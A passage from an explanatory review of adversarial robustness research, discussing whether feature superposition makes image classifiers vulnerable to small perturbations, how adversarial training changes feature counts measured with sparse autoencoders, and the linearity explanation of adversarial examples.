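The proofs show that standard training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the data equally well. This can happen even when the network has enough neurons to be robust, and more data does not necessarily fix it. The proofs also show that adversarial training can purify existing features or switch the network to different ones.

These results don't establish whether adversarial training learns new features or cleans up old ones in a deep network. In these models, the patterns are known in advance and at right angles to each other, and a single layer detects them. In a deep network, later layers build their features from earlier ones, so a small change in an early layer could alter every layer above it. Allen-Zhu and Li also keep the output weights fixed and raise the neurons' thresholds on a set schedule instead of training them.

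Some assumptions require unrealistic sizes. Li, Pan and colleagues require the number of input values to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Ignoring an unknown constant, ten clusters would need ten billion values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, since they also saw averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 values.

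The theorems also predict nearly perfect robust accuracy, which no network has achieved on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that part of the gap depends on the architecture. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 robust networks using six training methods and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. The smaller networks apparently cannot represent some of the robust features needed to classify these images correctly. Lee and Chung had to impose this limit in their theory of two-layer networks by keeping every neuron's weights at right angles to one robust feature, so the theory explains the consequences of the limit but not why a particular architecture has it.

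## Do overlapping features make networks easy to fool?

The proofs about purified, replaced and averaged features all describe patterns at right angles to each other. A layer with 500 activations has at most 500 such directions, but a network may have a use for many more features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, which means that an active feature also slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Attackers can exploit this interference in small artificial networks, but its importance in ordinary image classifiers is much less certain.

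### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that only has to copy its input through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h contains only m numbers, fewer than n. Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the narrow layer. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

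The smallest case is two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1), so h is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, so the first readout is correct and the ReLU sets the second to zero. If only the second is active, the reverse happens. The network makes a mistake only when both are active, which is rare if the features are sparse. The ReLU is essential. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while with a ReLU the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

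Elhage and colleagues trained another network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone can't remove, so the network also learned a slightly negative bias. The bias sets small false readings to zero, but it also makes real ones a little too low unless the weights grow to compensate.

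### How small overlaps add up

The bias works for ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. For example, suppose a feature is absent from the input, its direction overlaps by 0.05 with the directions of 100 other features, and its bias is −0.1.

| Change to the input | Length of the change | Interference added | Readout after bias and ReLU |
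|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour switched fully on | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One neighbour raised by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 |
| All 100 neighbours raised by 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The second and third changes have the same length, but the third adds ten times as much interference. On an ordinary input, at least three neighbours would have to be active to produce a false reading. If some overlaps were negative, the interference would also partly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could avoid this cancellation by lowering the neighbours with negative overlaps instead of raising them.

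The attacker could move the readout further by raising the feature itself by 0.5. But the feature would then be present at half strength, so a higher readout would be correct. Interference, by contrast, makes the network detect a feature that isn't there.

The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory add up under attack in much the same way. But those mixtures are a by-product of gradient descent, and adversarial training can remove them without losing any features. A layer with fewer dimensions than features can't remove the overlap without giving up some features. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can therefore remain the best solution even with unlimited training data.

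"Toy Models of Superposition" measured how vulnerable its models were to ℓ2 attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks had trouble with very sparse inputs because most of the ReLUs were off, a form of gradient masking, so the paper calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

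A short calculation helps explain the match. The readout of feature i depends on the inputs through row i of WᵀW, which looks like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). The largest shift an attack can cause in the readout is the attack's length times the row's length. If the feature directions have length one and are evenly spread, the row's squared length equals the number of features per dimension. In the example above, this is 1 + 100 × 0.05², or 1.25.

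Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a gradient attack that started from slightly noisy inputs to avoid masking, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. They conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to exploit.

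### Predicting attacks from the weights

These networks copy features and have no classes to confuse. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on classifiers. In their artificial task, each of k classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses all the inputs into m numbers and computes the logits z from those:

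h = Wₑx

z = W_d h

Row c of W_d is the direction w_c along which the network measures the evidence for class c. When m is smaller than k, these directions have to overlap, but the networks still classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. Because a fixed rule determines the correct label, Stevinson and colleagues could recalculate it after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

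To make the network choose class t over the original class s, the attacker has to raise z_t − z_s. A perturbation δ changes this difference by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, the change is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The trained networks encoded evidence from the inputs for class c in the narrow layer along nearly the same direction, w_c, that they used to read it out. The attack therefore changes those inputs roughly in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). It would change only the inputs for s and t if all the directions were at right angles, but when they overlap, it also changes the inputs for unrelated classes.

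A network might represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activations along (−1, 1). If class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with this vector is zero, so the attack does not change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 is instead at (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, so the attack lowers the inputs for class 3 by more than it changes those for classes 1 and 2. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the best attack depends on how the classes are arranged as well as on how tightly they are packed.

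PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output barely changed these figures. For the largest network, attacks without exact gradients matched the formula less closely. The similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs and 0.55 for a random search.

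The formula gives the best direction for any linear network of this form, even one whose classes don't overlap, so the match doesn't show that overlap causes the vulnerability. Shi and colleagues also caution against that conclusion. Stevinson and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments in which they changed the overlap.

When m equalled k, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested. The attacker could change the network's answer only by giving another class more evidence, which also changed the correct answer. A separate test kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

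They also varied the number of classes for two fixed widths. The table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension, presumably because it also includes errors the network would make without an attack. Adding classes makes the task harder, but this can't be the main reason robust accuracy falls, because a network with 10 classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while one with 8 classes in two dimensions had 11.1%.

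### Why attacks transfer

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain why an attack on one network often fools another. In their experiments, the data influenced how features were arranged. Features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles to each other when there was room, while features that never occurred together got opposite directions. Two networks trained on similar data might therefore develop similar overlaps.

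Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three versions of their task. They measured how similar two arrangements were by correlating the networks' tables of cosine similarities between classes. The correlations below are for six classes in two dimensions.

| Inputs that tend to be active together | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
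|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Those of paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Those of neighbouring classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

With uncorrelated inputs, many arrangements work equally well, and each network learns a different one. With the ring, nearly every network learns the same order of classes. One network's arrangement may be rotated relative to another's, but this makes no difference to an attacker, because rotation preserves every dot product in the formula. When two arrangements differ by more than a rotation, overlaps that push one network towards the wrong class may push the other away from it.

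Image classifiers trained from different starting weights also arrange their classes in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and the overlaps between classes had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across runs. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, were closer together. But when they started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. If shared arrangements explain transfer, attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks.

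### Attacks on image classifiers

The narrow layer in these transformers came just before the output because the final weights give the class directions exactly. For earlier layers, researchers would have to estimate the feature directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

For each successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues compared two lists with one number per class. The first was the dot product of the perturbation with the gradient of that class's logit, which measures how strongly the attack pushed the logit up or down. The second was the prediction from the overlaps, w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out the original class s and the target class t, which would have matched automatically. In one attack that changed a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

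The table gives the average correlation between the two lists for attacks with a budget of 2/255. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Dimensions per class (m/k) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers were also much less accurate on clean images, which might have affected the result. But for ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened, while clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%.

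The highest correlations are less surprising given that the narrowest layer on CIFAR-10 has only two dimensions, so an attack can move the activations only within a plane. Almost any movement from "truck" towards "car" will roughly follow the line between them, and this determines the effects on the other eight classes.

A more serious problem is that widening the layer hardly made the transformers more robust. As the layer widened from 2 to 10 dimensions, the average overlap between classes on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Robust accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Of the images they classified correctly before the attack, networks with the narrowest layer still classified about 20% correctly after it, and networks with the widest layer about 15%.

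Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images rose along with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, but robust accuracy didn't. Their argument seems right, but the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't the main reason these transformers are fragile. This overlap helps predict which other classes an attack will affect, but not how often the attack will succeed. Overlap in earlier layers could still be important, since widening the last layer may not reduce it.

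The same pattern of attacks can appear without a deliberately narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which leaves plenty of room for each class to have a direction at right angles to the others. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted and observed effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

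They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore unintentionally make networks more vulnerable. However, the correlation shows only that attacks follow the overlaps more closely. In the transformers with a narrow layer, the correlation changed greatly while robust accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so they expect interference to matter most in networks that are short of dimensions, and perhaps to be secondary elsewhere. Shi and colleagues also consider its role in deep networks in general unresolved.

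Several artificial examples show that a network can be fragile without superposition. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, each of the 10,000 weak inputs has its own coordinate, yet a linear classifier that sums them fails under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li's network has enough neurons to keep its patterns separate, but standard training mixes them anyway. Nakkiran's network for black and white images became fragile by memorising wrong labels.

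*Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) lists other proposed causes. One is a decision boundary tilted so that it passes close to the data. Another is too little regularisation, though this is hard to reconcile with Stevinson and colleagues' warning about weight decay. A third concerns the patterns that networks learn early in training, as described by the neural tangent kernel. Bereska notes that these explanations are not mutually exclusive.

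Gorton and Lewis think superposition might nevertheless be the primary cause. They argue that its effects can build up through a deep network, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can use them to target further features. But they can't measure how much superposition contributes, because they have no way to directly change the amount of it in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Elhage and colleagues declined to speculate about how many adversarial examples superposition explains in practice.

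### Fragile features or fragile arrangements?

Most of the evidence for Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features has an alternative explanation in terms of superposition.

| Observation | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes fool networks | They reverse faint patterns that predict the label | They activate many features slightly, and the interference adds up |
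| Attacks transfer | Networks learn the same fragile patterns | Similar data lead to similar overlaps |
| Networks can learn from relabelled attacked images | The perturbations contain useful patterns | The perturbations contain traces of many useful features |
| Robust networks lose clean accuracy | They stop using some predictive patterns | They have room for fewer features |

The main disagreement is about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature is fragile if its direction overlaps with the directions that separate the classes and robust if it is at right angles to them, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another.

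This leads to different predictions about width. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, standard training produced a robust network when there was a dimension for each class and a fragile one when there were too few, so fragility wasn't inherent in the task. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, extra dimensions wouldn't help, because the weak inputs themselves point to the wrong class after the attack. The transformers look more like the second case, at least in the last layer.

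The experiments with relabelled images don't clearly favour superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' formula, the best attack raises the target class's own inputs as well as those that overlap with it. A new network trained on the relabelled images could learn about the target class from the increase in its own inputs alone, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

Superposition can also account for attacks that don't transfer, such as the ones Nakkiran called bugs, if those attacks exploit overlaps found in only one network. The account is harder to test because it can explain both transfer and its absence. Researchers have to measure the overlaps first and then predict which attacks will transfer, as Stevinson and colleagues did in their artificial task.

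The two accounts could both be right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* combines them by proposing that adversarial training makes a network stop using its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions.

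## Does adversarial training reduce the overlap between features?

If interference between features makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it, either by moving the features' directions apart or by leaving the network with fewer features. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition after adversarial training in small artificial networks, and indirect signs of the same change in image classifiers. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the number of features in image classifiers can rise as well as fall. Results from the artificial networks are clearer because researchers know the features in advance. In image classifiers, researchers have to estimate the features, and both groups used sparse autoencoders to do so.

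### Estimating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the layer's space, and the SAE learns these directions from the activations alone. For a layer with activations x and a dictionary of D entries, where D is usually several times the number of activations, the version that Bereska and colleagues used computes

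z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Here d₁ to d_D are the dictionary's directions, each number in z is the strength of one entry, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises nonzero entries, so the SAE leaves most entries at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A TopK SAE, like those in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), instead keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.

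When Elhage and colleagues' network stored five features as the corners of a pentagon, neither of its two activations corresponded to a single feature. But a dictionary with one entry per corner can describe the activations with one entry when only one feature is active. To work out what an entry represents, a person can look at the images that activate it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this approach to vision transformers.

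The entries in an SAE's dictionary may not be the features that the network uses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on the same vision model from three different random starts learned quite different dictionaries. Only 29% of the entries matched an entry in another dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Gorton and Lewis compared reconstruction errors between networks, and Bereska and colleagues compared the number of entries in use, so neither group had to match individual entries.

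### Less interference in artificial networks

Gorton and Lewis first studied networks that copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional layer. They trained one set normally and another on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with each attack at most a tenth of the input's length. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack.

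In one closely examined pair of networks, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. A clean input activated only a few features in either network. Under attack, the standard network activated many interfering features, while the robust network activated nearly the same few features as on the clean input.

Gorton and Lewis explain this by noting that standard training penalises average interference, which is low for sparse features, whereas adversarial training penalises the worst interference an attacker can cause. Adversarial training therefore heavily penalises overlaps that rarely matter on ordinary inputs. They present this explanation as an intuition, not a derivation.

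The robust networks' features were arranged much like those of standard networks. This may seem to conflict with the lower interference, but a network can halve its average interference just by dropping features. If n features of length one are evenly spread over m dimensions, the mean squared overlap between two of them is

(n/m − 1) / (n − 1)

For 100 features in 20 dimensions this is 4/99, which gives a typical overlap of 0.20. Suppose adversarial training drops 30 features and the other 70 spread out evenly. Their typical overlap is 0.19, almost the same as before. But the average over all the original pairs falls by slightly more than half, because fewer than half of those pairs remain and any pair that includes a dropped feature has zero overlap.

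Gorton and Lewis's measure of superposition can't confirm that this happened. It is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, divided by the number of dimensions. It falls when a network drops features, but also when the network keeps them all and shortens their directions.

Less superposition doesn't explain all of the robustness either, because many adversarially trained networks were more robust than standard networks with the same number of features per dimension. This fits Gorton and Lewis's conjecture that the arrangement of features also matters.

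### Which features disappear?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, counts the features directly in the same kind of network, treating a feature as dropped if its direction vector is shorter than 0.01. At sparsities of 78%, 80%, 88% and 90%, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the standard ones. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears consistently there. At 70% sparsity or less, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 98% or more, both keep them all.

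To find out which features disappear, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features. They all start with the same random values, but the robust ones are multiplied by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by causing the network to drop its non-robust features.

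The result is less surprising given the attack budget, which is a tenth of the average input's length. The strong features determine nearly all of that length. The table gives approximate values calculated from Elimadi's data-generating code.

| Sparsity | Attack budget | One strong feature, when active | All active faint features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

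The attacker can erase every faint feature in a typical input with about half of the allowed perturbation length. Even the full length changes a strong feature by only about a quarter at 78% sparsity and a sixth at 90%. The experiment's design therefore makes the faint features fragile. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that an attacker can easily erase, but it can't show that real networks lose features for this reason.

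The comparison with standard training is more informative. At 88% and 90% sparsity, the standard network dropped no features, so the data alone didn't force the network to drop the faint ones. However, some of the features it kept may have been barely present. The network uses the same direction to store a feature and to read it back, so the value it recovers is proportional to the square of the direction's length. A direction of length 0.1 returns only 1% of the feature's value, yet it is ten times longer than the cutoff for counting a feature as dropped.

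In Elimadi's earlier experiment with equal features, all 100 had the same size and sparsity, so none was more fragile than another. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them, which fragile patterns in the data can't explain. A more likely reason is that each extra feature adds interference, which does more harm under attack, so the network represents fewer features regardless of which ones they are.

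Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more with other features than the kept ones did. The printed formula, WWᵀ, compares the layer's 20 dimensions, whereas comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. This may be a misprint, since averaging over kept and dropped features requires 100 rows, one per feature. Even with the correct formula, the overlap measured for dropped features would mean little, because Elimadi normalises the directions before comparing them, and the angle of a direction that was originally shorter than 0.01 hardly affects the network.

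If the calculation used the right matrix, the result for the kept features is more useful. Many of them had a total overlap close to −1, which is the value for a feature that has one exact opposite and is at right angles to all the others. Twenty dimensions have room for 20 such pairs, or 40 features, so all 30 strong features could be arranged this way. That would be consistent with the dip in vulnerability that Gorton and Lewis saw with opposite pairs.

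### Lower SAE error in ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis studied ImageNet classifiers from a public collection, with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They call the networks ResNet-18s, but the networks were probably ResNet-50s. The four layers they studied have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, and according to Stevinson and colleagues, a ResNet-18 ends in 512 dimensions and a ResNet-50 in 2,048.

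Gorton and Lewis trained TopK SAEs on these layers, with dictionaries eight times as large as the layer and 8, 16 or 32 active entries per input. At all three settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features, and more of them are active at once, so an SAE of fixed size should reconstruct its activations less accurately.

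They also counted how many dictionary entries an image activates. In the deepest layer, clean images activated 126 entries on average and PGD examples activated 351. In earlier layers, PGD raised the count by 12% to 39%. An attack that works through interference should raise the count. But Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked images produce activations in standard networks that ordinary images rarely produce, and an SAE might need more entries to describe any unfamiliar activations, whether or not interference caused them. The large increase is also specific to PGD, since one-step FGSM attacks raised the count in the deepest layer by only 2%.

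The case for less superposition in these networks depends on whether anything else could lower SAE error. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another cause. They also argue that predicting a surprising result counts in favor of their hypothesis, even if someone later finds another explanation. That seems fair, but at least two other causes of the lower error are plausible.

One alternative explanation is redundancy. Carletti and colleagues found that robust convolutional networks have more feature maps that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose a layer's activations vary in 20 independent directions and an SAE can use only eight entries, each covering one direction, so it leaves out 12. If half of the units become copies of the others, the activations vary in only ten directions and the SAE leaves out two. Its error falls sharply, although no features overlapped in either case. This explanation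 is inferred from two separate sets of experiments and would need to be tested on the same networks. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training the SAEs, which removes differences in average level and overall size but not the duplication.

The other alternative is a change in how variation is distributed among directions. In the vision model in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one direction accounted for 96% of the variation in the activations, and the SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variation unexplained. After an intervention on 50 neurons reduced that direction's share to 4%, the SAEs left 41% unexplained. The error as a share of the variation outside the dominant direction rose much less, from 34% to 43%. The original total error was low mainly because the dominant direction was easy for the SAEs to describe.

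A similar problem may affect language models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found that sparse autoencoder error in GPT-2 was 2.65% lower after adversarial training. But the activations also varied in fewer directions, which could lower the error by itself.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues measured the number of features instead of the reconstruction error. Simply counting the dictionary entries that ever become active would give a rare, weak entry as much weight as a common, strong one. To avoid this, they add up each entry's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share p of the activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

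F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − p_D ln p_D)

F is 4 if four entries each have a quarter of the activity, and about 2.6 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference. They define superposition as F divided by the actual number of neurons, so a layer is in superposition only if this ratio is above 1.

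They checked the measure on 100 artificial networks that represent 20 features in five dimensions. The SAE-based estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights. They then used PGD to train small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they compared the number of effective features after adversarial training and after standard training.

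| Task or layer | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | Often more at a moderate budget, fewer at a large one |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, particularly in early layers |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, middle layers | About the same |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

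The effect also depended on the network's width. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with only eight units or filters lost features on every MNIST task, while the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained features even with ten classes. Narrowing the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in the deep layers and weakened the decrease in the early ones.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one without it must lose some features. For the ResNet-18, they suggest that attackers can easily exploit the simple patterns that early layers detect, whereas deep layers can safely add features. These explanations fit the overall pattern, but the counts aren't enough to determine what the added features do.

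Another of their experiments suggests one reason robustness could use up capacity. Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, reduced the number of effective features in small networks by up to half. Bereska and colleagues propose that a network trained with dropout stores each feature in several units so that the feature survives the loss of one, which leaves room for fewer features. The near-duplicate maps in robust convolutional networks might use up space in the same way, but these experiments don't test that.

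Several results remain unexplained. Bereska and colleagues don't know why a moderate budget sometimes adds features while a larger one removes them, or why the number of features falls most in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, contrary to the general trend. The difference between the counts for clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large, with no clear pattern.

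### How far to trust the counts

The number of effective features depends on the SAE's settings. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the SAE's dictionary on a simple artificial task, the count levelled off if the penalty λ was 0.1 or more. With λ = 0.01, it kept growing because the SAE split single features into several entries. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, and they used λ = 0.1 for all the image classifiers.

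Even with identical settings, an SAE may pick up different features in two networks because their activations differ in size. Suppose an SAE has a single entry whose direction has length one, and a feature of strength a lies along it. The SAE's training loss is lowest when it records the strength as a − λ/2, or as zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, any feature weaker than 0.05 is recorded as zero. If adversarial training doubled all the activations, a feature of strength 0.03 would rise to 0.06 and be detected, even though the layer's directions and superposition hadn't changed. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardising the activations. The SAE settings that Bereska and colleagues list do not include that step, so changes in activation size may have contributed to their results. Such changes wouldn't easily explain why the results depend on task and width, unless activation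 size also depends on them, which is possible.

An increase in effective features also doesn't necessarily mean an increase in overlap. Bereska and colleagues report the effects of adversarial training relative to the standard network's count, which doesn't show whether the layer has room for the added features. A layer with 512 units that goes from 100 effective features to 200 can keep them all at right angles, so by their own definition it isn't in superposition before or after. But if it goes from 500 to 1,000, the features have to overlap. The increases on two-class tasks in wide networks seem more likely to fit without overlap, because these networks have many units and little to represent.

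### Do the studies conflict?

The studies measure four different quantities:

| Study | Networks | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Artificial, 100 features in 20 dimensions | Features per dimension and interference | Both fall |
| *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* | Artificial, 100 features in 20 dimensions | Directions longer than 0.01 | Fewer |
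| Gorton and Lewis | ImageNet classifiers | SAE error with a fixed number of entries per input | Falls |
| Bereska and colleagues | Classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Effective features over a whole dataset | More or fewer |

SAE error and the number of effective features can move in opposite directions, because the error depends on how many features a single input activates, while the effective count depends on how many the network uses over all inputs. Suppose a standard layer has 40 features and every image activates 20 of them. A TopK SAE with eight entries per image will leave out most of them. Suppose adversarial training then gives each of ten classes its own group of eight features. The number of effective features doubles to 80, but the SAE error falls because eight entries are now enough to describe any image.

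The results are also compatible if the effect depends on capacity, as Bereska and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in the artificial networks, which have five times as many features as dimensions, and in the ImageNet classifiers, which have to distinguish a thousand classes. The number increased mainly in wide networks with easy tasks and in the deep layers of a ResNet-18 with only ten classes to separate.

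Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability seems to predict that it should, and Bereska and colleagues present the increases they found as evidence against this. That evidence is weaker than it appears, because some of the increases may not involve any overlap. The increases do count against a simple version of Elimadi's account, in which adversarial training only removes features. A network that drops 30 fragile features and adds 60 robust ones would have the same total as one that keeps all its old features and adds 30, so the count alone can't distinguish the two. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one SAE jointly on a standard and a robust network to see which features they share.

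### The missing experiment

Even if adversarial training reliably reduced superposition, that wouldn't prove that lower superposition makes a network robust. Adversarial training also changes which frequencies a network uses, how large its gradients are and how much its feature maps repeat each other, and the lower overlap might be a side effect of any of these changes. To find out, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition in a real network directly, keep its training data and clean accuracy as similar as possible, and measure its robust accuracy.

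Bereska and colleagues propose doing this by changing the architecture, for example with an activation function designed to discourage superposition.

In the closest experiment, Stevinson and colleagues widened the last layer of their vision transformers, which greatly reduced the overlap between class directions but hardly raised robust accuracy. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these directions to future work. The same transformers would be well suited to measuring that effect, because finding the class directions doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. If adversarial training made the transformers much more robust without reducing the overlap, something other than less overlap in the last layer would have to explain the gain.

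## Does it work by making the output change more slowly around each input?

Explanations based on fragile, mixed or overlapping features are hard to test in real networks because researchers first have to identify the features. A geometric explanation doesn't require this, because it describes only the function that the network computes. If the loss rises slowly in every direction around an image, a small perturbation can't do much damage, whatever features the network uses. Researchers have tested this by directly penalising fast changes in the loss during training, and some of the resulting networks are about as robust as adversarially trained ones. But adversarial training with a single-step attack can make the loss change so sharply around each image that the network loses all its robustness.

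### Too linear, or not linear enough?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. The usual speculation at the time was that the networks are extremely non-linear. In a linear model, tiny changes to thousands of input values can add up to a large change in the score. They expected the same build-up in deep networks, because designers choose functions such as the ReLU partly to keep networks nearly linear and therefore easy to train. The success of FGSM supported their view, since the method is exact only for linear models.

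They also worked out what adversarial training does to a linear classifier. With weights w, a bias b and a label y of +1 or −1, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss under attack is therefore

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

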